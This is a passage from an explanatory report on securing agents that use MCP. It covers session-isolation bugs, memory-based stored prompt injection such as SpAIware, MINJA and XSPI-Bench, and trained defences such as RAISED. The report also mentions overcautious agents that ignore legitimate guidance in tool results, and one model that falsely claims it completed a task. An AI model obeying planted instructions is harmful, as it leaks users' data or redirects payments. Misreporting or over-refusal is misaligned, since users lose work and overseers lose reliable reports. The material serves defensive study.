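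Most of the official SDKs didn't follow this recommendation. GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (March 2026) reports that only two of ten, those for C# and Go, tied sessions to users. The advisory concerns the Ruby SDK, in which an attacker who knew a session identifier could open a new connection that replaced the victim's. The attacker then received the victim's tool results, and the victim received nothing. This attack needs no injected text, so an attacker can exploit an isolation failure without prompt injection.

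The Python SDK had a related flaw. Its servers looked up a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the sender was the person who had opened it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (July 2026). The reply to an attacker's message went to the victim under the older HTTP transport, as in `oatpp-mcp`, and to the attacker under the newer one. Since version 1.27.2, the server records the principal that created each session and treats a request from any other principal as if the session didn't exist. MCP's July 2026 version has no protocol session to steal, but servers that issue state handles have to protect those.

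### Organisations, users and one user's conversations

The cases so far crossed a boundary between organisations or between users. Ordinary access control gives the least protection to a third boundary, between two sessions of the same user.

A server usually has the information it needs to keep different organisations' data apart. A valid token identifies the user, the user's account belongs to a company, and the server can compare that company with the owner of each record. The rule is clear, but Asana's bug shows that code can still fail to apply it correctly. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, has a category for isolation failures in servers shared by several customers or users. Its examples include a host that reuses one context for different users and a server process that fails to clear its state between requests.

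The boundary between users within one company is harder to define, because colleagues are supposed to share some things. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that works for a research group. It learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them to a shared guide, which is useful to everyone. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent draws on the guide and reveals the scientist's unpublished work. Both people are allowed to use the guide, so a rule that only checks who can access it would allow the leak.

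A single OAuth client can also represent many people, because a hosted application may connect to the server as one client for all its users. According to OSV, the Python fix then separates applications but not their users, unless the server also reads each user's identity from the token.

Identity checks often can't distinguish between two sessions of the same user. Maria's conversations about hiring and invoices have the same principal, and they may use the same token with the same scopes. If the invoice session requests something from the hiring session, the server grants the request because Maria is allowed to have it. Even the repaired Python SDK would accept a request in which one of her conversations used the other's session identifier, because the principal matches.

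Checks on stored memory have the same limitation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which three measures each blocked leaks between simulated users: splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking the owner of each search result. Maria owns every note in her case, so all of them would pass.

A server can separate one user's sessions if it records something other than the user's identity. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026) describes another flaw in the Python SDK, in an optional feature for long-running tasks. Any client could list other clients' tasks, read their results and cancel them. The fix adds a session marker to each task's identifier, and by default the server shows each session only its own tasks. The marker identifies a protocol session, so it could separate two of Maria's conversations, but not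 if her host runs both over the same protocol session.

Maria's conversations need to be isolated from each other, even though she can't steal from herself, because the agent may read text from different people in each one. A similar problem arises in web browsers when someone has a bank's site and an unknown site open in neighbouring tabs. The browser keeps the two sites' data apart even though the same person opened both.

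### Counting the possible leak paths

Willison's three ingredients for data theft make it possible to calculate what separating Maria's sessions would achieve. A possible leak path combines one untrusted source, one private source and one outward tool, meaning a tool that can send data out. If a session has $u$ untrusted sources, $p$ private sources and $o$ outward tools, it has

$$u \times p \times o$$

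possible paths.

Suppose Maria's agent reads supplier invoices and public bug reports, both written by outsiders. It can also read a private code repository, the payroll files and the contract archive, and it can send email and post public comments. If one session has access to all of these, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible leak paths. For example, instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice could make the agent email the payroll files to an attacker.

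Now Maria's company splits the work between two sessions, keeping every source and tool. The intake session has the invoices, the bug reports and the commenting tool. The records session has the three private sources and the email tool. The intake session has no private data, so it has 2 × 0 × 1 = 0 complete paths. The records session reads nothing an outsider wrote, so it has 0 × 3 × 1 = 0.

Suppose someone wants the records session to have information about the invoices, and lets the intake session write a notes file that the records session reads. An instruction in an invoice or a bug report can then get into the notes and reach a session with private data and email, which restores six of the twelve paths. If the records session also writes notes that the intake session reads, private data can reach the commenting tool, and all twelve paths return.

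| Arrangement | Possible leak paths |
|---|---|
| One session with everything | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 |
| Two sessions with nothing shared | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| The records session reads the intake session's notes | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 |
| Each session reads the other's notes | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The notes file may have a legitimate purpose, since Maria may need information from both sides to compare an invoice with the contract behind it. Everyone involved has permission to read and write the file, so access control doesn't block it. The next section covers how often such stored text misleads a later session in practice.

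The number of paths doesn't measure risk. Going from twelve paths to six doesn't halve the danger, because an attacker needs only one, and a leak from payroll may matter far more than one from the repository. The count also depends on classifying each source correctly. If the archive holds a contract drafted by the other party, it is an untrusted source as well as a private one. The records session then has 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 paths before anyone creates a notes file.

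Something other than the model also has to enforce the split. If the intake session still has a tool for reading the payroll files, and only its instructions tell it not to use it, an injection may lead the model to use it anyway. Each session needs its own context and a tool scope that excludes the other session's tools. Giving each server its own set of tool names within a single context is not enough. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) reports that attempts at session isolation ran into this limit because the model still read everything together.

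### What isolation can do about injection

Isolation limits what an injection can reach. When the sessions are separate, a supplier who takes control of the intake session can't obtain the salary figures, whatever instructions the invoice contains.

The supplier can still misuse the tools and data that the intake session has. The agent might post an embarrassing public comment under the company's name, or report an unpaid invoice as paid. Neither would break an isolation rule, because the agent would be using its own tools and data in ordinary ways. A narrower session reduces the possible damage but doesn't make the model better at recognising an injection.

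*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small experiment with simulated robots, which did not involve MCP. A language model controlled two agents, Alice and Bob. When one call to the model chose both agents' actions, an injection in Alice's observations also affected Bob in 60% of runs. The figure for the same condition was 100% in an earlier phase, and with only five runs per condition, neither figure is precise. Giving each agent a separate call stopped the injection from spreading through the shared prompt. Separate calls did not make either agent resist the injection when it was in both agents' observations.

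## Injected instructions that persist into later sessions

When an agent session ends, the host discards its context, including any injection that existed only there. In stored prompt injection, the agent saves the injected text in one session, and the text influences a later one. The text can survive in a notes file, like the one that reopened the leak paths between Maria's two sessions. It can also survive in the agent's long-term memory, in instruction files that a coding agent loads at the start of every session, or in data that a tool keeps, such as a support ticket.

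Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to send the supplier's payments to a different bank account from now on, and Maria's agent saves this as a rule while filing the invoice. Two weeks later, after deleting the invoice, Maria opens a new session and asks for a list of payments due. The agent loads its notes and lists the wrong account. Nothing in the new session came directly from an outsider, and the rule looks like one Maria gave the agent herself.

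ChatGPT had this weakness in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave it a long-term memory. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes an attack on its macOS app. When a user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, text on the page made it save an instruction to its memory. In every later chat, that instruction made ChatGPT display an invisible image from the attacker's server. The image's address contained the conversation, so fetching the image sent the conversation to the attacker.

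Rehberger first reported in May 2024 that a web page could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He demonstrated the data theft in June. OpenAI fixed the app in September by blocking the use of images to send data out, but a web page could still plant a memory when he published his post.

### Four stages of a stored injection

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such attacks into four stages. In the injection stage, the attacker's text arrives through some normal route. In the persistence stage, the system stores something derived from that text beyond the end of the session. In the incorporation stage, a later session brings the stored material into the model's context. In the activation stage, that material changes the agent's answer or actions in the way the attacker wanted. The stored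 material doesn't have to match the original wording, as long as the original text's influence survives.

An agent can store an outsider's text even when the text contains no request to save it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways agents write to long-term memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or follow its developer's standing instruction to save whatever seems important. The system may also summarise a long conversation to save space, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires a request in the attacker's text. Dash and colleagues' attacks on the agents OpenClaw and Hermes succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, where success meant that the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory.

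Xie and colleagues compare the process to stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing a small program, the site saves the comment, and each later visitor's browser runs the program with that visitor's access to the site. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *Bad Memory* and liken ordinary prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, in which the malicious program affects only the request that carries it. With either kind of stored attack, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left, and the victim only has to use the service normally.

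The analogy with stored cross-site scripting is weaker once the stored text is retrieved. A browser reliably runs a script it recognises, while a model may ignore a stored instruction. A script stops working if a summary changes its characters, but an instruction can survive being summarised. Web developers can also reliably prevent the attack by encoding a comment so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it, but no equivalent encoding exists for text that a model reads.

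### How often an attack gets through all four stages

Xie and colleagues built XSPI-Bench, a set of 486 test cases, for an agent similar to OpenClaw. The cases cover online shopping, travel and finance, and the agent had 14 tools in each domain. The attacks used three storage channels: the agent's memory, its workspace files and data kept by its tools. Each attack was designed to change a fact the agent relied on, bias a choice between options, or alter what the agent did with its tools.

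Xie and colleagues tested five models and ran each case three times. Every run started in a fresh sandbox, a test environment cut off from other systems. In the first session, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something. The researchers then discarded the conversation and opened a new session that kept only the sandbox's stored state. In this session, the agent received an ordinary request from the victim. The researchers used records of file changes and tool calls to check whether the agent had written the text and later read it back. They used fixed rules to decide whether the attack had worked where possible, and a language model judged the other cases. Human reviewers agreed with that model in over 98% of a sample.

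If $N$ is the number of attempts, $N_W$ the number written, $N_I$ the number later incorporated and $N_A$ the number activated, then

$$\frac{N_W}{N}\times\frac{N_I}{N_W}\times\frac{N_A}{N_I}=\frac{N_A}{N}.$$

Each rate counts only the attacks that survived the stage before it. The results for three of the models in the shopping domain, with the overall averages, were as follows:

| Model | Written | Incorporated | Activated | End to end |
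|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| Average, all five models and three domains | 77.4% | 86.3% | 64.6% | 41.9% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.975 × 0.987 × 0.688 gives 0.662, which matches the last column. Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives about 43%, slightly more than the reported 41.9%, because a product of averages generally differs from an average of products. For example, the end-to-end rates of GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B average 31.5%, but multiplying their average stage rates gives 39.0%. GLM-5.1 seldom saved the text but always acted on it once it came back, while Llama-3.1-8B did nearly the reverse, so neither model had a high rate at both stages.

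These two models would need different protection, although their end-to-end rates are close. When an attack failed at the writing stage, the agent had explicitly refused in 71.3% of cases. Failures to incorporate the stored text were less deliberate, since in 79.4% of them the agent never searched its store. The storage channel therefore mattered a great deal, because text that the system always loaded came back every time, compared with about half the time when the agent had to look it up.

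The attacker's goal made an even larger difference. End to end, attempts to change a fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change an action 35.5%, and attempts to change a preference 6.8%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to how much authority the stored text needs. An agent with no competing information can accept a false fact, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. The low average for preferences doesn't hold in every case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate in finance was 41.2%, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points over the three repetitions.

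The 41.9% average comes from tests in which the attacker's text arrived as the request in the first session, as if the attacker were a user. That matches an agent whose users share a store, or one that answers messages from strangers. A stranger's invoice would reach Maria's agent as a tool result, which models learn to give less weight than a user's request, so the average doesn't estimate how often such an invoice would take over her agent.

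The result is also limited because the five models tested include no flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. The results still give little reason to expect stronger models to be safe, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest end-to-end rate in all three domains.

### Attackers with less access

An earlier attack, MINJA, also relied on a memory shared by all users. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that the attacker was an ordinary user and that the agent consulted similar past cases. The attacker asked questions with added reasoning that linked, for example, one patient's records to another patient's number. The agent saved these exchanges, and the attacker repeated the process with less and less added text until the saved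 questions looked normal. When the victim later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved these cases and followed the same false link.

In 98.2% of attempts, the agent produced the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored, and 76.8% of the victims' questions then triggered it. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. On one medical dataset, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100, presumably because genuine cases crowded out the false ones. The rate stayed above 80% on a second medical dataset and on a shopping agent.

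In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control only a web page. They tested Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first with tasks that led the agent to the page and then with unrelated tasks. The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent stored its memory. It was about 77% when the agent kept its history word for word, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it condensed its experience into lessons. Yang and colleagues deny that rewriting memories is a valid defence, since some attacks still get through. They are right that an attacker can keep trying, but a fall from 77% to 15% or less is larger than anything their tested defences achieved. Their setup also favoured the attacker, because for agents with a searchable memory the first phase contained 300 rounds of tasks designed to bring the agent to the page.

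*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to Maria's case. In one example, an imported note changes who should receive a travel reimbursement, and the agent names the wrong recipient after the note is gone. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When an agent had retained a rule from an outside document, it followed the rule in a later session 59.38% to 76.39% of the time, depending on the combination of agent and model. In 55.71% of such cases, averaged over the four combinations, it also finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour that might have alerted anyone.

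These percentages exclude cases in which the agent didn't retain the rule. The first task also included a request to adopt a workflow convention, which made the agent more likely to save one. A smaller test with Claude Code and Claude Haiku 5.5 counted all cases. A test page contained a seller's instruction to remember to rank the seller's product first, although it had the lowest score. The agent retained the instruction in 60% of cases and followed it later in 42.5%, compared with 2.5% when the page was clean.

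Gadgil and colleagues were more reassuring about this step, finding it difficult to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite its own memory files with outside text. But they explored this only informally and give no rates. They also targeted different files, which held standing instructions and project knowledge that an agent may guard more carefully than its ordinary notes.

For their main experiment, they therefore planted the text directly in the files, skipping the first two stages. In ten trials per condition, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a rule that would have exposed the user's private login key, but in nine trials it followed one that installed outdated software with known security holes. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it installed the software in eight trials and recommended the attacker's chosen credit card in all ten.

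A model that refused a planted rule often left it in place. In ten sequences of consecutive sessions, Opus 4.7 refused the login-key rule every time, but the rule was still in the file at the end of each sequence. A user who later switches to a cheaper model would expose that model to the same rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because the code it had written in the first session made the request look normal. GPT-5.2 didn't install the outdated software, but it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

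### Checking text before the agent saves it

*The Price of Safety* (2026) divides defences by whether they act when the agent writes an entry, when it reads one back, or just before an entry affects a decision. Blocking a bad entry when it is written would be simplest, but automatic filters have done poorly at this.

Xie and colleagues tried four open-source filters on their attacks. The filters detected between 0% and 14.8% of them in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared in the second. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4o as a filter. With a prompt written specifically for their medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one dataset but none of the 135 aimed at a shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the 135 medical queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

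False facts are even harder to filter. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, his own memory system. Its filter caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a test set and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts containing suspicious words. But it let through all 360 plain false statements, such as a wrong number of music playlists. These made up only 1.2% of the memory but cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%. Planting false facts isn't strictly prompt injection, but changing facts was also the attack goal with the highest success rate in XSPI-Bench. No filter can detect a wrong bank account number from the wording alone.

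A person could approve each entry before the agent saves it. Maria might notice a changed bank account and phone the supplier, but she would be less likely to if the agent asked her to approve thirty notes a day. Embrace The Red advised ChatGPT users to review their saved memories regularly, which requires the same attention after the entries are saved. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested human approval, so their results don't show how many bad entries it would catch.

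### Recording where an entry came from

A system that can't judge whether an entry is true can still record its source, but that record has to survive the agent's own rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an agent reads a web page and writes a note about it in its own words, so that the note looks like the agent's own knowledge. The paper calls this laundering. Its remedy is to fix an entry's authority by its origin at the time of writing. According to Karunanidhi's summary of the results, this stopped every attack while preserving all legitimate use.

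Other designs keep the record outside the model's control. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry and records which earlier entries the model derived it from. It argues that the information-flow labels some agents use are lost when the model writes a new entry based on old ones. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), the platform's metadata determines an entry's authority, however trustworthy the summary sounds.

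Correctly labelling the source of a stored entry may not stop an agent from retrieving it. Aegis ranks stored entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. At the default setting, trust could outweigh a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 in similarity because their phrasing resembled the questions, so the defence had no detectable effect.

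Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust, and accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0% on a collection where most of the untrusted entries were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4.2%, because the ranking excluded every entry that contained an answer. An accounts department would have this problem daily, since the amount Maria owes is in a document her supplier wrote. Karunanidhi suggests reserving space in the search results by trust level instead of lowering scores, but he hasn't built this. His negative results are more credible because they concern his own product, though they cover only one system and one ranking method.

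### Separate stores and expiry

A separate store for each task would limit how far a planted rule can spread, because Maria's hiring sessions would never load notes from her invoice sessions. In a study by So and colleagues, separate stores kept other people's passwords out of the context. This supports the general idea, but the study concerned users and doesn't show what a split by task would achieve. Such a split wouldn't help if Maria files invoices and lists payments as part of the same task, because both sessions would use the same notes. She would also have to tell the agent that she prefers euros once for every store.

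Expiry limits how long an entry can do harm. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang and colleagues inserted four unrelated sessions between the attack and the test. Among cases where the agent had first retained the rule, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The system would therefore have to delete entries itself rather than rely on the agent to forget them.

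Zombie Agents tests automatic deletion, because some of its agents had a fixed-length memory that dropped the oldest text as new text came in. Ordinary injections disappeared once the memory had filled up. The researchers' own attack remained in memory in every round because it made the agent revisit the malicious page, which added a fresh copy each time. A time limit would have the same weakness if the system counted from the latest copy. Dong and colleagues, who did not test expiry, add that an attacker who uses the agent directly can plant an entry just before the victim arrives.

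### Treating the agent's own memory as untrusted

A host could also treat every retrieved entry as untrusted, since any of them may contain an injection. Yang and colleagues tested three defences that reword the prompt, and their attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each. One defence put markers around outside text and told the model never to obey anything between them. The markers enclosed the web page but not the retrieved memory, so the test showed that marking web pages doesn't protect memory, but it didn't show whether marking the memory itself would.

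Stricter designs take the decision away from the model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new entries in an untrusted holding area until the software that runs the agent promotes them. Trusted memory then accepts only structured entries with little authority, such as a currency setting, which the paper acknowledges makes memory less expressive. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* adds a check before each risky action that compares the action's risk with the authority of the memory it relies on. With this check, Maria's agent could still use a note from an invoice to answer her questions, but the note alone could not authorise a payment to a new account.

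## The case for training models to resist injected instructions

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains three instructions: quote a reference number when paying, disregard an earlier invoice that this one replaces, and email the payroll file to an outside address. An agent listing Maria's unpaid invoices should follow the second instruction but must not follow the third. All three come from the same sender through the same tool, so the agent can't separate them by source and has to consider whether each one serves Maria's request.

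Fixed rules handle this badly. If the agent must ignore every instruction in a document, it lists the cancelled invoice as unpaid. If it may follow instructions from approved suppliers, one dishonest supplier can get the payroll file. People who favour training argue that a capable model can tell these instructions apart, because its context contains both Maria's request and the invoice. The file server can't, because MCP doesn't send it the conversation. Training also protects every application that uses the model, and administrators don't have to work out in advance which servers are dangerous together.

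The model making this judgement has also read the attacker's text, which the attacker may have written to mislead it. Only tests can show how reliable the judgement is.

### Ranking, marking and filtering text

The markers that separate the user's message from a tool result help only if the model treats the two differently. Wallace and colleagues proposed instruction-hierarchy training in 2024, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from tools. The model trains on examples in which instructions from different levels conflict, and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked one.

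*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences with its own training method. Of these, SecAlign++ is the closest to that method. It gives untrusted text its own marker and trains the model on pairs of the model's own responses, a preferred one to the genuine instruction and a rejected one to the injected instruction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The injected text goes before or after the genuine input at random, so that the model can't just learn to ignore whatever comes last.

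Marking untrusted text can also work without any training. In the version of spotlighting that Dhouib and colleagues tested, the host puts special symbols around every tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between those symbols. Microsoft uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In a related technique, prompt sandwiching, the host repeats the user's task after each tool result so that the model reads the task last.

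A detector is a separate program that checks text before the agent reads it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier with 86 million parameters. In the tests by Dhouib and colleagues, when it flagged a tool result, the host replaced the entire result with a notice that it had omitted the data. Maria's agent would then lose the invoice amount along with the injection. This kind of detector also judges each tool result without knowing what the user asked for. The agent's model does have that information, which is why using it to resist injections is attractive.

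### Ignoring too much

Training against injections can make a model ignore instructions it should follow. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user asks an agent to change a password, and one of the tools sends a verification code by email. The original model reads the email, enters the code and finishes. A model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete the whole task.

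They attribute this to an imbalance in training. Training repeatedly penalises the model for following injected instructions in tool results, but gives it much less reason to follow legitimate ones. The model can then do well in training by using tool results as information without acting on any guidance in them.

Dhouib and colleagues show seven such tasks for Gemma-4-12B, none of which contains an attack. The original model finished all seven. After SecAlign++ training it finished three, and after ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers it finished none. In one failure, a tool reported the corrected record to release, and the model released nothing but claimed to have completed the job. The researchers chose or designed the tasks to display the problem, so the counts don't show how common it is. But the pattern is familiar from ordinary software, where error messages often include the next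 step, and an agent that can't act on them is not much use.

A model that abandons tasks also looks safer in a test, so Dhouib and colleagues report both how often attacks succeed and how often the model completes the user's task during an attack.

### Training a model to match its own behaviour

The RAISED method starts from the observation that the original model already behaves well when there is no injection. Training therefore only has to make the model behave as if the injection weren't there, without teaching it a new way of handling tool results.

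The method uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed, and training changes the other, the student. The teacher first produces its own practice material, in independent steps:

1. It invents a small task, with a user request, three to six working tools written as Python functions, and an automatic check for success.
2. It tries to complete the task using those tools. The researchers keep only attempts that pass the check.
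3. It writes injections and places them in some of the tool results. At this step it can't see the user's request or the full solution.

Many of the invented tasks require the agent to act on a tool result. The result may include a necessary step that the user never mentioned, instructions for recovering from a failed action, or notice that an apparently finished job is still pending. In some tasks, the legitimate guidance is worded like an injection, so the student can't succeed by learning to distrust that wording. The researchers collected 10,000 successful runs for each model.

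The student then learns from the teacher, a process called distillation. At each point in a run, the teacher has a set of probabilities for the next token, computed from the clean context. The student sees either the same context or one with injections added, each for about half of the examples, and training pushes its probabilities towards the teacher's clean ones. If $q_i$ is the teacher's distribution at position $i$ and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)$ is the student's, training minimises the average over runs of

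$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big),\qquad h'_i\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\},$$

where $h_i$ is the clean text so far and $\tilde h_i$ is the same text with injections. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal.

Suppose the teacher, given a clean invoice, assigns 90% probability to opening the next invoice and 10% to stopping. Given the same invoice with an injection added, the student assigns 50% to each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Training reduces it by moving the student's probabilities back towards 90% and 10%. The rest of the invoice is the same in both contexts, so training does not teach the student to ignore it.

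The clean examples keep the student close to the original model in ordinary use. Dhouib and colleagues checked this on 500 harmless questions without tools, using the same training runs for three methods. The divergence from the original model was 0.001 after self-distillation, 0.029 after DPO and 0.044 after ordinary fine-tuning. They say this drift may contribute to the unfinished tasks, but they don't claim that it causes them.

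### What RAISED achieved

The main tests used AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging, and AgentDyn, whose tasks can include helpful instructions from third parties. The results for Gemma-4-12B were as follows:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed, under attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attack success |
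|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The two trained models resist attacks far better than the others. RAISED and SecAlign++ stop about the same share of attacks, but RAISED lowers ordinary performance by only a point or two, while SecAlign++ lowers it by 16 points on AgentDyn. Prompt Guard 2 more than halves the attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the agent then completes fewer tasks under attack than with no defence, presumably because the detector removes data that the agent needs.

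Spotlighting made Gemma slightly worse on both tests but helped a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B. With spotlighting, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, the same as with RAISED, and the model completed slightly more tasks. On AgentDyn, the rate was 0.5% with spotlighting and 0.1% with RAISED. So a model that already follows instructions well may get most of the benefit from a few added symbols and a sentence of explanation. This fits the argument that capable models can make the distinction, although it makes special training look less necessary for them.

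SecAlign++ had about half as many training examples as RAISED in the table, so the comparison needs some care. Dhouib and colleagues also trained another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, with SecAlign++ for longer. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% for RAISED, but the model's score on a test of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, so more training would not have fixed SecAlign++.

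The choice of practice tasks also mattered. When the researchers stopped steering the teacher towards tasks with legitimate guidance, Gemma's task completion on AgentDyn fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, close to the 55.5% it reached when they used an existing collection of tool-use conversations instead.

RAISED has limits that matter for MCP. The injections in its training and main tests appear only in tool results, so it provides little evidence about tool poisoning, which MCPTox found needs differently written attacks. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because the student copies the teacher, it also picks up the teacher's ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool.

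### What developers report about current models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests in coding and computer-use settings, without the extra safeguards it uses in production. But the card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

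*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

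The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser test scenarios. This is a good result, but it can't establish that the true rate is zero. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no vulnerable one about 5% of the time, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

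OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) gives results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 selected attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. With safeguards on, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, because they come from two Gray Swan tests that don't measure quite the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the results Schneier quotes, which include Opus 5, and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which include Astra. Attacks succeeded about a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol, and about a third as often against Astra. This suggests that Opus 5 resists better, but a different mix of attacks or different safeguards could change these ratios.

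OpenAI's internal test gives a much lower attack success rate for Astra. Averaged over single attempts, indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for Sol. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained it through self-play, so that finding vulnerabilities no longer depends on slow human work. OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra to resist attacks. A model should do well against an attacker like the one it trained with, so the Gray Swan results are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

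OpenAI's card also includes a test called agent-to-agent communication, which resembles a prompt injection. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none, though Astra still interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

### The setting and the safeguards

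A single rate for a model hides large differences between settings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

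Safeguards made a much bigger difference in a browser. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 with reasoning on succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Most of the protection in that product therefore came from the safeguards rather than the model itself. An MCP host that uses the same model without them may be much less secure than the product's published rate implies.

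The VentureBeat article also distinguishes between rates per attempt and rates per scenario. If a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and exactly one attempt succeeds in 20 of them, the rate per attempt is 2% but the rate per scenario is 20%. Both rates are correct, so a developer can report the lower one to make its results look better.

A result also applies only to the version that the developer tested. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how the new models handle high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Jailbreaks are users' attempts to get around a model's safety rules, not prompt injections, but the decline shows that gains from safety training can partly disappear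 in the next version.

### What happens when attackers try again

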